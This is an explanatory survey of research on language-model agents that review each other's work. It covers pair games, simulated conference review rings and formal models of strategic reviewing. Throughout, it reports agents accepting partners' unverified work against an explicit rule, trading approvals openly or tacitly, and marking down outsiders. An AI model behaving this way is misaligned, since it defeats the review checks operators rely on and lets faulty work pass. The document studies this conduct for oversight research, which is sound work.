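# Collusion and mutual approval among language-model agents that review each other's work

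## How agents review each other, and what counts as collusion

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code interpreter or a file system. These agents now write code, mathematical proofs and research papers, and other agents check the results. In a review pipeline, an agent's work is accepted only after one or more other agents approve it. This saves human reviewers a lot of reading, but it works only if the reviewing agents judge the work on its merits. Researchers have begun to study failures in which agents approve their partners' work without the required checks and, under some conditions, mark down everyone else's.

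### Forms of review pipeline

In the simplest pipeline, review runs in one direction. A coding agent proposes a change to a program, and a reviewing agent reads the changed lines, usually with a description and the results of automatic tests, then approves the change or sends it back. The reviewer sees only what the pipeline passes on, which may leave out how the coding agent reached the result. The operator can start the reviewer afresh for every change or let it keep a record of earlier ones. The operator also chooses how the reviewer is rewarded. Some reviewers have only their instructions, while others receive feedback on whether the changes they approved later worked. *LH-DECEPTION*, a simulation of long-running work, uses one-way review with memory. A supervising agent evaluates a worker's progress and updates its trust in the worker, and a separate auditor reads the full record afterwards.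 The worker never reviews the supervisor, so it can't offer approval in return.

Two agents that review each other's work can trade approvals. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) builds a game around this arrangement, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses the game. It lasts ten episodes. In each episode, both agents use tools to solve separate tasks, such as analysing a piece of code, and the system logs every tool call. The agents then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. In the version that produces collusion, each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters of a log that typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and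 the rule requires both agents to reject.

Each agent in this game sees its own task and its peer's messages. It remembers all earlier episodes, including a private note it writes at the end of each one. Both agents earn 10 points whenever either one gives a correct verdict on whether the work was correct. They are also instructed to follow the rule, but no points depend on it. The agent receives its points only as text, and the model's weights stay fixed, so anything an agent learns during the game comes from its own record.

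In a panel, several reviewers assess an author's work and a decision-maker accepts or rejects it. At large computer-science conferences, reviewers score and discuss each paper, and area chairs and programme chairs build the programme from their recommendations (Littman, *Communications of the ACM*, 2021). *AgentReview*, a 2024 simulation by Jin and colleagues, gives the roles of author, reviewer and area chair to language models. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the deciding agent with a formula that accepts the 27% of papers with the highest mean scores.

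In Li and colleagues' simulation, each language-model reviewer is given an honest score for a paper instead of reading it, along with last round's cutoff and forecasts for the reviewer's own submissions. The reviewer then chooses to report the honest score or, in runs that allow it, a false one. Each decision is a separate call to the model, so the reviewer has no memory beyond what that call contains. Its stated goal is to get its own papers accepted, and in some runs its allies' papers too.

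In *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents given the profiles of real researchers review 100 synthetic papers. Three agents assess each paper against a shared rubric. A matching program assigns the papers, partly based on the reviewers' bids, which state the papers they want to review. Colluding reviewers receive a list of their partners' papers and instructions to favour them, while honest reviewers know nothing about any alliance.

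These differences limit what each design can show. Agents in the pair game can drift into favouritism that nobody suggested. Li and colleagues give their agents a chance to cheat and count how often they take it. Zhou and colleagues tell their agents to cheat, so their results are evidence about the effects of cheating but not about whether agents would start it themselves.

### The terms

Collusion means reviewers favouring each other against the rules or purpose of the review, either by open agreement or by tacitly adjusting to each other. A group that does this is a ring, its members are allies, and everyone else is an outsider. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) studies rings that form a cycle. For example, agent A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's, C reviews A's, and all three are generous. No two of them trade favours directly,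 but every paper in the cycle has a high chance of acceptance whatever its merit.

In reciprocal approval, two agents approve each other's work, each in return for the other's approval or in expectation of it. For example, agent A passes B's database script despite a known bug because B passed A's script yesterday. If the two agents discuss such a bargain but then review honestly, that does not count as collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a colluding act as evidence, not just talk. It looks for groups of agents that coordinate on a hidden objective of their own, and it measures the harm to the shared objective.

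Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it, whatever the motive. For example, an agent might approve all forty code changes in its queue without opening a file, even though it has no ally among the authors and expects nothing in return.

Unsupported acceptance is approval without the evidence that the review rules require, even if the work is correct. For example, an agent in the pair game carefully studies its peer's summary, finds it convincing and accepts without having received the complete log. This is not rubber-stamping, because the agent did examine something. The reverse also happens when a reviewer receives the full log and approves without reading it. That approval has the required evidence but is still a rubber stamp. Luo and colleagues detect unsupported acceptance with a program that compares the log with the messages, which can confirm that the evidence arrived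 but not that the reviewer read it.

Sabotage is giving a competitor's work a lower score than the reviewer believes it deserves. A reviewer that thinks a rival's paper merits an 8 but reports a 5 commits sabotage, and it needs no ally to do so. A reviewer that reports a 5 because it finds the paper mediocre is just harsh. The two reports look the same in the record, and Li and colleagues can tell them apart only because their simulation fixes the honest score in advance.

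### Two agents that never communicate

Suppose two agents review each other's work for weeks without exchanging messages, and both end up approving everything. Whether they have colluded depends on what leads each agent to approve, and the arithmetic of the pair game shows why the partner's behavior may have no influence.

Luo and colleagues derive that an agent without the log expects 10*p* points from its verdict if it accepts and 10(1 − *p*) if it rejects, where *p* is the probability that the peer's work is correct. Accepting therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* exceeds one half. The agents in their environment solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. These averages don't depend on the partner's verdict, so each agent could work out separately, from its own feedback alone, that accepting scores higher, with no understanding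 between them. The agents could also trade approvals, because the game is repeated and each earns points when its peer accepts its correct work, but neither needs a trade to start approving.

Changing the partner can test whether an agent approves work in expectation of approval in return. If it does, agent A should stop approving B's work when B starts to reject A's. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran something close to this test in the same game, with a smaller message allowance and three models. The agents exchanged messages about their tasks, but the pairs that used one of the models, GPT-6-Luna, came to accept each other's work without any explicit agreement. Cahyono then stopped the reward and replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent that rejected everything. The remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna,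 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Most of that behaviour looks like a habit of leniency, since the agents kept approving a partner that gave them nothing in return. But it also depended partly on the partner. With their former partners, the GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time and the Gemini agents 100%, and both rates fell with the new one. Part of the drop may have come from the agents no longer getting anything in return, or from the new partner repeatedly citing the rule.

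The silent pair is therefore a case of unsupported acceptance on both sides, and it becomes collusion only if at least one agent adjusts its approvals to the other's. Some published figures include both cases. Luo and colleagues, like Cahyono, count an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept without the complete log, so the silent pair counts as colluding even if each agent would have approved any other agent's work just as readily. Faulty work passes either way, so the immediate harm to the operator is the same. The remedy may differ, because separating the pair ends an exchange of approvals but does little to change a habit that each agent would repeat with its next partner.

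### How a weaker paper wins

Collusion can take a place from an outsider only when places are limited, as they are at a conference. None of the cases so far involves this. Li and colleagues use the scoring scale of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the possible scores are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Four reviewers score each paper, and the mean determines whether it is accepted. A colluding reviewer gives an ally's paper a 10, and a saboteur gives a score two steps below its honest one, so an 8 becomes a 5.

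In a hypothetical case, two papers compete for one place. A ring member's paper deserves a 6. Three reviewers give it 6 and an ally gives it 10, so its mean is 7.0. An outsider's paper deserves an 8. Two reviewers give it 8 and two saboteurs give it 5, so its mean is 6.5 and it loses the place to the weaker paper.

| Who deviates from honest scoring | Ring member's paper | Outsider's paper | Accepted |
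|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 6, 6, 6 (mean 6.0) | 8, 8, 8, 8 (mean 8.0) | Outsider's |
| The ally only | 6, 6, 6, 10 (mean 7.0) | 8, 8, 8, 8 (mean 8.0) | Outsider's |
| Two saboteurs only | 6, 6, 6, 6 (mean 6.0) | 8, 8, 5, 5 (mean 6.5) | Outsider's |
| The ally and one saboteur | 6, 6, 6, 10 (mean 7.0) | 8, 8, 8, 5 (mean 7.25) | Outsider's |
| The ally and two saboteurs | 6, 6, 6, 10 (mean 7.0) | 8, 8, 5, 5 (mean 6.5) | Ring member's |

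Under honest scoring, the papers are 2.0 points apart. The ally's score closes 1.0 of that gap and the two saboteurs' scores close 1.5, so neither move is enough alone. If the papers were closer in quality, the ally's 10 would be enough, and the loss would also be smaller. The two 5s don't have to come from the ring, because any reviewer with a competing paper has some motive to mark a rival down, and formal models of sabotage quantify that motive. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores before averaging would reverse the result, giving the ring member's paper 6.0 and the outsider's stronger paper 6.5.

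Accepted value is the total true quality of everything accepted, and the damage from collusion is how far it falls below what honest review would have achieved. Here it falls from 8 to 6, a loss of a quarter. The loss is this large only because there is a single place and the two papers differ widely in quality. A ring that displaces papers of nearly equal quality can take many places from outsiders while hardly lowering accepted value.

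### The human precedent and the two claims

Human reviewers formed collusion rings before language models did. Littman described a group of authors at an artificial-intelligence and machine-learning conference who told each other the titles of their papers, although reviewers were not supposed to know who had written what. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's submissions, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Then they wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied area chairs in private. Colluders occasionally sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring. Littman did not name the conference and relied on the programme chairs who had investigated the case. More recently, Zhou and colleagues recount, the organisers of AAAI-27 reported evidence that reviewers had coordinated outside the platform to be assigned each other's papers, and responded with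 constraints against pairs of authors reviewing one another.

Littman also concluded that papers accepted through collusion displaced deserving ones, because conferences accepted between 15% and 25% of submissions and many capped the number. The claim that reviewers approve each other's work too easily and the claim that this shuts out the best work need separate evidence.

To test whether agents approve each other's work too easily, an experimenter must either know what evidence reached the reviewer or plant faulty work and see whether it passes. The pair game meets this requirement. It also shows that easy approval doesn't always lead to bad outcomes. Because 87% of the work is correct, most unsupported acceptances let good work through, and the harm comes from accepting work in the incorrect 13%.

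The pair game can't be used to test whether the best work is shut out, because it has no outsiders and no limit on how much the agents may accept. Neither can a code pipeline that merges every approved change. When several agents compete to have one version merged, an ally's approval can keep another agent's version out. Even then, the rejection of a strong submission is only weak evidence of collusion, because honest review is noisy. Littman reports that when the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same tenth of submissions in 2014, one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers the other had accepted.

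A fair test therefore needs ground truth (a measure of quality independent of the reviewers being studied) and a comparison with honest review of the same submissions. Simulations can provide both. Zhou and colleagues ran one simulated conference both with honest reviewers and with colluding ones. On a ten-point scale, colluders gave their partners' papers scores about two points higher than their honest co-reviewers did, but the effects on the conference as a whole were comparatively modest.

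## What formal models of strategic reviewing predict

In a formal model of review, the modeller sets the quality of every paper and the goals of each reviewer in advance, then uses algebra or repeated simulation to calculate how much good work dishonest reviewers keep out. Most of these models describe human journals and conferences, and represent reviewers as simple rules or optimising formulas. Some results apply directly to language-model agents. For example, the chance of meeting an ally on a panel depends on the number of seats and allies, whether the reviewers are people or agents. Only experiments can show whether agents pursue the goals assumed in the formal models.

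### Referees who reject better work than their own

Thurner and Hanel (2010), in *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists*, simulated 1,000 scientists who write papers and referee each other's. Each scientist has a fixed ability, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The quality of a scientist's papers varies around that ability with a standard deviation of 5. Two randomly chosen referees vote on each paper, and a coin toss settles a split vote.

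"Correct" referees accept a paper if it is at least as good as the average recently accepted paper. "Random" referees vote at random because they lack the time or competence to judge. "Rational" referees protect their own standing. They sabotage any paper better than their own average work by rejecting it, and they accept any paper between 90 and that average.

With only correct referees, the average quality of accepted papers settles above 120, about two standard deviations better than the average submission. When 10% of the referees are rational, the average quality of accepted papers drops by about 10 points, almost one standard deviation.

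A few rational referees can do a lot of damage. Suppose correct referees set their bar at 120, which about 4% of submissions reach. A rational referee of average ability accepts everything from 90 to 100, which is about 31% of submissions. When one referee in ten is rational, 18% of papers go to one rational and one correct referee, and a mediocre paper that the rational referee accepts then has a 50% chance of getting in. Nearly 3% of all submissions get in this way, about as many as pairs of correct referees admit on merit, so roughly half of the accepted papers are mediocre. The bar also falls, because correct referees base it on recently accepted papers.

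In Thurner and Hanel's model, once more than 70% of referees are rational, accepted papers are on average no better than submitted ones. Asking referees for higher standards makes matters worse, because only the correct referees comply. They accept fewer good papers, while the rational referees go on accepting mediocre ones. Thurner and Hanel also simulated a crude ring, in which 10% of authors accept one another's papers regardless of quality. Average accepted quality fell from about 122 to 117, and ring members got their papers accepted about twice as often as everyone else.

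A rational referee in this model does harm in two ways, by rejecting strong papers and by accepting weak ones. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer (2017), in *Can editors save peer review from peer reviewers?*, separated these two behaviors. They gave some selfish referees the same minimum standard as honest ones, a quality of about 114, which only the top tenth of submissions reach. These referees still rejected anything better than their own work, yet the average quality of accepted papers fell very little or not at all as their numbers grew. It collapsed only when the selfish referees also accepted papers with a quality as low as 90.

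Strong papers suffered when selfish referees with low standards dominated the pool. More than half of the rejected papers were then better than the average submission, compared with about 45% under honest referees with a fixed standard. But the 10-point drop that Thurner and Hanel found is mainly evidence that a few lenient votes can let many weak papers into a selective journal. It is much weaker evidence about the harm from envious rejections.

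### A conference with limited places

In Li and colleagues' model of a conference, a weak paper takes a strong one's place, unlike in Thurner and Hanel's model, where the journal can accept any number of papers. The language-model reviewers described earlier play a small version of Li and colleagues' game. The main version uses numerical agents. Each agent calculates how many acceptances it can expect, now and later, from each option, subtracts the expected loss from a ban, and picks the best option, with a little random error.

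The standard conference has 500 agents, split evenly among five research areas, and runs for 20 review rounds, which represent two or three years. In each round, an agent gets a research budget and a few ideas. It can drop an idea, write it up honestly with more or less effort, or fabricate a result. A fabricated result looks stronger, but the agent is banned for two rounds if a reviewer notices. Four reviewers from the same area estimate each paper's quality with some random error, and each area accepts its top 27% of papers.

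Li and colleagues tuned the honest version of their model until its statistics resembled those of real venues. When an independent committee reviewed some NeurIPS submissions a second time in 2021, 23% of decisions changed, as did about half of the accepted list. In the model, the figures are 27% and 48%. There are no comparable figures for tuning the dishonest versions, because no venue knows how often its reviewers cheat.

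The same conference then ran in four worlds:

- In the honest world, every reviewer reports the score it believes.
- In the sabotage world, reviewers may also mark rivals down.
- In the collusion world, ring members may boost allies' papers.
- In the combined world, both moves are available, and ring members count the whole ring's acceptances as their own.

By default, rings of five make up 20% of each area. Each dishonest review has a 1% chance of being audited, and a reviewer who is caught can't submit for two rounds. All four worlds share the same agents, ideas and reviewing errors, so any difference in the accepted list comes from the dishonesty.

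### Why a ring gains more from sabotage

When a saboteur's low score pushes a rival's paper below the cutoff, a paper from the queue of rejected papers takes its place. The saboteur can't choose which one, and Li and colleagues treat them all as equally likely to move up. If *q* of the *Q* papers in the queue belong to the saboteur, the saboteur's expected gain is *q*/*Q* acceptances. A member of a ring of *k* agents, each with *q* papers in the queue, counts any member's acceptance as a gain, so its expected gain is *kq*/*Q*. The chance of an audit depends only on the reported score, so the ring multiplies the expected gain from one act of sabotage by *k* without changing the risk.

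Being in a ring can make sabotage worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise report honestly. In a made-up case, 50 agents each have one paper in the queue, one low score in ten opens a place, and a suspended saboteur would lose half an acceptance. With a 1% risk of suspension after an audit, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 acceptances. A lone saboteur's expected gain is 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.002, so it does better to report honestly. For a member of a ring of five, the expected gain is 0.1 × 5/50 = 0.010, twice the expected loss.

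The result depends on ring members valuing an ally's acceptance as much as their own. When Li and colleagues made the numerical agents value only the acceptance of their own papers, ring members sabotaged at 14% of opportunities and other reviewers at 17%, so membership no longer raised sabotage.

### How often a paper meets an ally

An ally can help only if it gets to review the paper. Take an author with *m* allies in a pool of *A* agents, and a paper with *R* reviewers whom the conference draws at random from the other *A* − 1 agents. Each seat on the panel holds an ally with probability *m*/(*A* − 1). Adding up the *R* seats gives the expected number of allies on the panel, which Li and colleagues call the exposure index:

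*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1)

The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at most *E*, the average number of allies per panel. Each panel that includes an ally adds at least one to the total number of allies, so the average per panel is at least the share of panels with an ally.

The chance that no seat goes to an ally gives a lower limit. The first seat goes to a non-ally with probability 1 − *m*/(*A* − 1). Each later seat is slightly less likely to do so, because fewer non-allies remain. The chance that all *R* seats go to non-allies is therefore at most (1 − *m*/(*A* − 1))^*R*, which is at most e^(−*E*) because 1 − *x* never exceeds e^(−*x*). The chance of meeting an ally thus lies between 1 − e^(−*E*) and *E*.

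With 50 agents, 4 reviewers and 4 allies, *E* is 4 × 4/49, or 0.33. The chance that at least one reviewer is an ally lies between 0.28 and 0.33. Its exact value is 1 − (45 × 44 × 43 × 42)/(49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 0.30.

If the pool grows tenfold and the ring stays at five members, the chance also falls about tenfold. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger pool protects review under random assignment. This holds only while rings stay small, because *E* stays the same if a ring grows in proportion to the pool.

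Bidding removes the protection that a large reviewer pool gives under random assignment. Suppose *m* allies bid to review the paper, and the conference grants each bid independently with probability π before filling the remaining seats at random. At least one bid succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − π)^*m*, which doesn't depend on the size of the pool. With four allies and π = 10%, this probability is 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34, so the chance that an ally reviews the paper is at least 0.34, however large the pool is.

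| Agents in the pool | *E* | Chance of an ally under random assignment | Chance of an ally with 10% of allies' bids granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.34 |

These figures are for four reviewers and four allies. The last column assumes that the random draw can still pick an ally whose bid failed, so its value for a small pool is well above the floor.

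A grant rate of 10% may be low. In the conference that Zhou and colleagues simulated, colluders who coordinated their bids got 62% to 64% of the assignments they wanted, compared with 18% to 23% under honest bidding. The pool had only 140 reviewers, and the partners worked on similar topics, so they were often assigned each other's papers even without colluding. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated a larger conference, with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, where simply bidding on a partner's paper raised the chance of getting it from 0.3% to 31%.

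A top score from an ally often doesn't change the decision, because the paper would have been accepted anyway or is too weak to reach the cutoff. Li and colleagues found that such scores changed the decision for about 31% of the papers that received them. In a pool of 10,000 under random assignment, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. That share rose to 43% when the conference granted 10% of allies' bids, and to 71% when it granted 30%. For a ring of five, the shares were 0.055%, 11% and 29%. The larger ring does better partly because several allies can be assigned to the same panel.

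### What the numerical agents did

Collusion mostly changed which papers were accepted, while sabotage made the scores less informative. When every agent could submit three papers a round, each 1% of reviews that were dishonest changed 4.4% of the accepted list under collusion and 0.7% under sabotage. Sabotage lowered the correlation between a paper's mean score and its true quality by 0.20, while collusion barely changed it. This is probably because a colluding ring boosts only its own few papers, while any reviewer with a competing submission can sabotage other papers.

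The figure of 0.20 probably overstates what purely calculating saboteurs would do. One act of sabotage gains the saboteur so little that the small random error in the agents' choices often determines whether it happens. Sabotage lowered accepted value by about 7% with that error and by 1.5% without it.

Sabotage became a serious and stable problem when past scores determined how many papers an agent could submit next time, since a low score then hurt a rival for several rounds. Agents without random error took 61% of their chances to sabotage under this rule, compared with 10% under the fixed limit, and accepted value fell by 13.5%.

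Collusion on its own reduced accepted value only slightly when rings were small, by about 0.2% with rings of five. Li and colleagues then put a single ring of varying size into an area of 100 agents. The loss was 0.5% with 10 members, 14.8% with 50 and 41.2% with 90.

The exposure index helps explain why the loss grows so fast. On the average panel, a member of the 10-agent ring has 0.36 allies, while a member of the 50-agent ring has about two. One top score among four can get a paper accepted only if it was already near the cutoff. Two scores of 10 raise a paper that deserves a 3 to a mean of 6.5, so weak papers start to score higher than good ones.

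Members have a reason to let the ring grow well beyond ten, because each gained most when it had about 35 members. At that size, members had 84% more papers accepted per round than when everyone was honest, or 128% more if they could also use sabotage.

Joining a small ring offered little protection against a large one. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 agents shared an area, members of the three smallest were worse off than if nobody had colluded. A member of the ring of three lost 0.054 acceptances per round, nearly as much as the 0.064 lost by an agent in no ring. Members of the ring of 20 gained 0.173.

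Newcomers also lost places when the conference allowed only agents with accepted papers to review. In a population growing from 500 to 2,000 agents, established agents' acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' in the honest world and 2.7 points higher in the combined world. Newcomers had the same spread of ability as established agents, so the larger gap reflects who was allowed to review.

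### Why average quality can stay almost unchanged

Li and colleagues also let the agents choose allies in every round, up to a cap. In these runs, collusion changed which items were accepted far more than it lowered their total quality.

| Agents in the pool | Allies per agent | *E* | Papers on the honest list that lost their place | Change in accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.12 | 12% | −0.3% |
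| 1,000 | 103 | 0.41 | 27% | −2.7% |
| 500 | 105 | 0.84 | 36% | −6.5% |

The share of displaced papers rose with *E* along a single curve. Li and colleagues fitted the curve to pools of 50 to 250 agents, and it predicted the share in pools of 500 and 1,000 with a typical error of about two percentage points. Accepted value fell sharply only when alliances covered much of the pool. In areas of 100 with no cap, agents allied with about half of their area, and accepted value fell by 35%.

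The list of accepted papers changes a lot but loses little value because most of the swaps happen at the cutoff. A single boost gets a paper accepted only if it was already close to the cutoff, and the papers it displaces are usually the lowest-ranked of those accepted.

In Xing and Brian's simulation, colluders made up 5% of the reviewers and pushed 70 honest papers out of the programme. The average true quality of the accepted papers fell by 0.002 standard deviations. If the conference accepts a quarter of its 6,000 submissions, the total loss is 1,500 × 0.002, or 3 standard deviations. The 70 displaced papers were therefore, on average, only about 0.04 standard deviations better than their replacements. Their authors still lost their places, and the conference's published statistics would not show it.

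The average can stay nearly steady even when some of the best work is rejected, though. If the same conference lost a paper two standard deviations better than its replacement, the average would fall by 2/1,500, or about 0.0013 standard deviations. That is less than the change Xing and Brian recorded, so a modeller has to look at the top papers directly.

In Zhou and colleagues' conference of 100 papers, 23 of the 30 papers that an independent grader rated highest were also among the 30 with the best review scores under honest review. The number was 22.3 on average when about a fifth of the author-reviewers colluded, and 22.9 when half did. Honest review therefore missed seven of the top papers, and collusion added less than one to that on average. The grader was a language model that read only titles and abstracts, although its scores agreed well with the quality levels that Zhou and colleagues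 had built into the papers. Neither their colluders nor Xing and Brian's were instructed to mark outsiders down, so both results concern inflated scores for allies and do not measure the effect of sabotage.

### How far the assumptions hold

In Thurner and Hanel's model and in Xing and Brian's, authors keep writing papers of the same quality however badly reviewers behave, though real authors may respond to bad reviewing. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by letting agents choose how much effort to put into a paper. An older model went further, with a scenario in which authors who receive an unfounded review put only 10% of their resources into their next submission, according to the notes to its code in the CoMSES library of simulation models.

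*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) considers a different response, in which authors change the kind of research they do to suit the reviewers. It points out that a venue could then accept as many papers as before while their results become less reliable or less important. Most of these simulations compare honest and dishonest review of the same submissions, so they would miss that loss.

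The models also leave out or simplify the people who make the final decision. When Thurner and Hanel's paper appeared, a journal publisher objected that editors watch for conflicts of interest and protect the integrity of decisions, as reported in Dacey (2010), *Peer review highly sensitive to poor refereeing, claim researchers*. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer added editors to the model and found that editors could reduce the damage but not remove it. Editors can also cause damage themselves. In a model by Wang, Kong and colleagues (2016), in *Editorial behaviors in peer review*, making 10% of editors biased lowered the quality of accepted papers by 11%, compared with 7% for biased reviewers. An agent that makes the final decision in a review pipeline therefore deserves the same suspicion as the agents whose reviews it receives.

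In Li and colleagues' model, agents know the chance of an audit and have forecasts of their own acceptances. Its fixed rings exist from the start, so the model doesn't address why allies keep their promises. Xing and Brian examined that question for strangers who agree to exchange favourable reviews. Once a reviewer has its partner's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort, risks punishment and can't change how the partner reviews the reviewer's own paper. Both therefore do better by scoring honestly, however valuable an acceptance is. Because both can foresee this, neither bids for the other's paper.

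Reviewers who meet repeatedly can be better off keeping the deal. Suppose a reviewer who keeps it gains *g* and gives up *w* in each round, and a cheated partner never cooperates again. A reviewer who cheats saves *w* once but forfeits *g* − *w* in every later round. If δ is the weight a reviewer puts on the next round, including the chance that there is one, keeping the deal is worthwhile when δ is at least *w*/*g*. This threshold is 0.4 when *w* is 40% of *g* and 0.08 when *w* is 8% of *g*.

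Collusion is easier to sustain when inflated reviews take little effort, and language models can write a convincing favourable review with almost none. When Xing and Brian cut the effort of an inflated review from 40% of its value to 8%, roughly the change from handwritten to machine-assisted reviews, the share of simulated reviewers able to sustain collusion rose from 68% to 92%. Collusion also depends on memory. An agent with no record of earlier reviews can't punish a partner that failed to reciprocate, so by this reasoning it has no basis for trading favourable reviews.

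Reciprocity can also take a fairer form, in which a reviewer works carefully because others reviewed its own work carefully. In simulations, Squazzoni and Gandelli (2013), *Opening the Black-Box of Peer Review*, found that reciprocity improved review only when it was based on disinterested standards of fairness. Otherwise, it could make evaluations more biased.

The assumption that agents calculate their advantage is the least likely to hold for language models. Cahyono's agents kept approving work after the reward had stopped, which an agent maximising points would have no reason to do. In the language-model version of Li and colleagues' game, ring members sabotaged outsiders more than their payoffs could explain. Both results show more favouritism than the formulas predict, so the formal models may understate how readily language-model agents approve allies and mark down everyone else.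 The formulas for the chance of meeting an ally are more reliable, because they depend only on how the conference assigns reviewers.

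## Experiments with pairs of agents that check each other's work

In the formal models, reviewers favour allies because the modeller gave them that goal. In the pair game of Shi, Zhang and Yang, described earlier, nobody tells the agents to help each other. The agents test Python functions for bugs, answer questions from a database and extract records. Accurate verdicts earn them points, but the rule requires them to reject their partner's work because the complete log never arrives. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the average log had 5,289 characters, about five times what an agent could send.

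### How often ten models colluded

Shi, Zhang and Yang ran ten models through 50 task sequences each. Luo and colleagues report that in 93.6% of the runs, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log. In its account of the study, Rzeczpospolita adds that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes and that mutual acceptance became the norm in 79% of runs.

Luo and colleagues also recalculated the results by model for ten of the 50 sequences, using the transcripts that Shi, Zhang and Yang released. In the table, collusion "settled in" if it began by the sixth episode and lapsed at most once afterwards.

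| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted | Runs in which collusion settled in | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% | 82.0% |
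| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% | 86.0% |

With only ten runs per model, a gap of a few points means little, but Gemma 4 31B stands out because six of its ten pairs never colluded.

### Three routes to mutual acceptance

In some pairs, one agent pointed out in the chat that the full log wouldn't fit and proposed that both accept, and the other agreed. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash bargained openly like this in 90% of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common pattern (62.5%) was that one agent accepted without the log and earned points, and the other then lowered its own standard. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually concluded separately, without discussing it, that they could ignore the rule (68%).

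An agent can imitate its partner's verdicts even if the two never discuss them. After each episode, the feedback shows whether the partner judged the agent's work correctly. If the partner judged correctly and the agent is confident that its answer was right, the agent can infer that the partner accepted it.

Shi, Zhang and Yang used a language model as a judge to identify open bargains, with a prompt that Cahyono reprints and reuses. The judge counts an agreement only if one agent commits to accepting and the other commits in response, or if one proposes a shared rule for accepting and the other explicitly agrees. In Cahyono's experiments, an agreement by this standard preceded collusion in 5 of 15 Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs, 4 of 15 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. These agents could bargain for only two rounds of messages, compared with five in the original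 game.

The open bargains are collusion on any reading, because the agents trade approvals. In silent drift, both agents accept work without support at the same time. Cases where one agent follows its partner are harder to classify, because the second agent may be returning a favour or may only have noticed that accepting earns points.

### How large a penalty would make rejection pay

Because most of the work is correct, accepting it blindly earns an agent far more reward than rejecting it. An operator might try to correct this by penalising agents that accept faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be.

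Suppose an agent without the log believes that its partner's work is correct with probability *p*. A right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, but accepting faulty work costs an extra λ, so that mistake earns −(1 + λ). The expected payoffs are:

- for accepting, *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)
- for rejecting, −*p* + (1 − *p*)

Accepting pays better when the top expression is larger than the bottom one. Adding *p* to both sides and moving the terms in (1 − *p*) to the right gives

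2*p* > (1 − *p*)(2 + λ).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(4 + λ) > 2 + λ, so blind acceptance pays whenever

*p* > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

With no penalty, the threshold is one half. Solving for λ instead shows that rejection pays only if

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.86, the right-hand side is 1.44/0.14, or about 10.3. A right verdict scores 10 points more than a wrong one in the game and 2 units more here, so one unit is worth 5 points. The operator would have to deduct about 51 points for each faulty piece of work accepted, five times what a correct verdict earns.

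The required penalty rises steeply as the agents become better at their tasks, because blindly accepting work then goes wrong less often. It is 36 units at *p* = 0.95 and 196 at *p* = 0.99. A penalty set for today's agents would therefore be too small for better ones.

The incentive to accept work blindly doesn't explain why some models collude much more than others. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of their tasks, so the incentive was about the same for both. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna pairs colluded in 49% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs in 85%. Gemma 4 31B had a slightly stronger incentive than either but mostly kept to the rule.

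### How agents talk themselves out of the rule

Agents follow the rule at first. In Luo and colleagues' own ten runs with Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode. The number of pairs that colluded then rose as follows:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs colluding, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

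The feedback causes this change because it does not take the rule into account. After 91% of rejections in these runs, the agent received a message that it had reached the wrong verdict.

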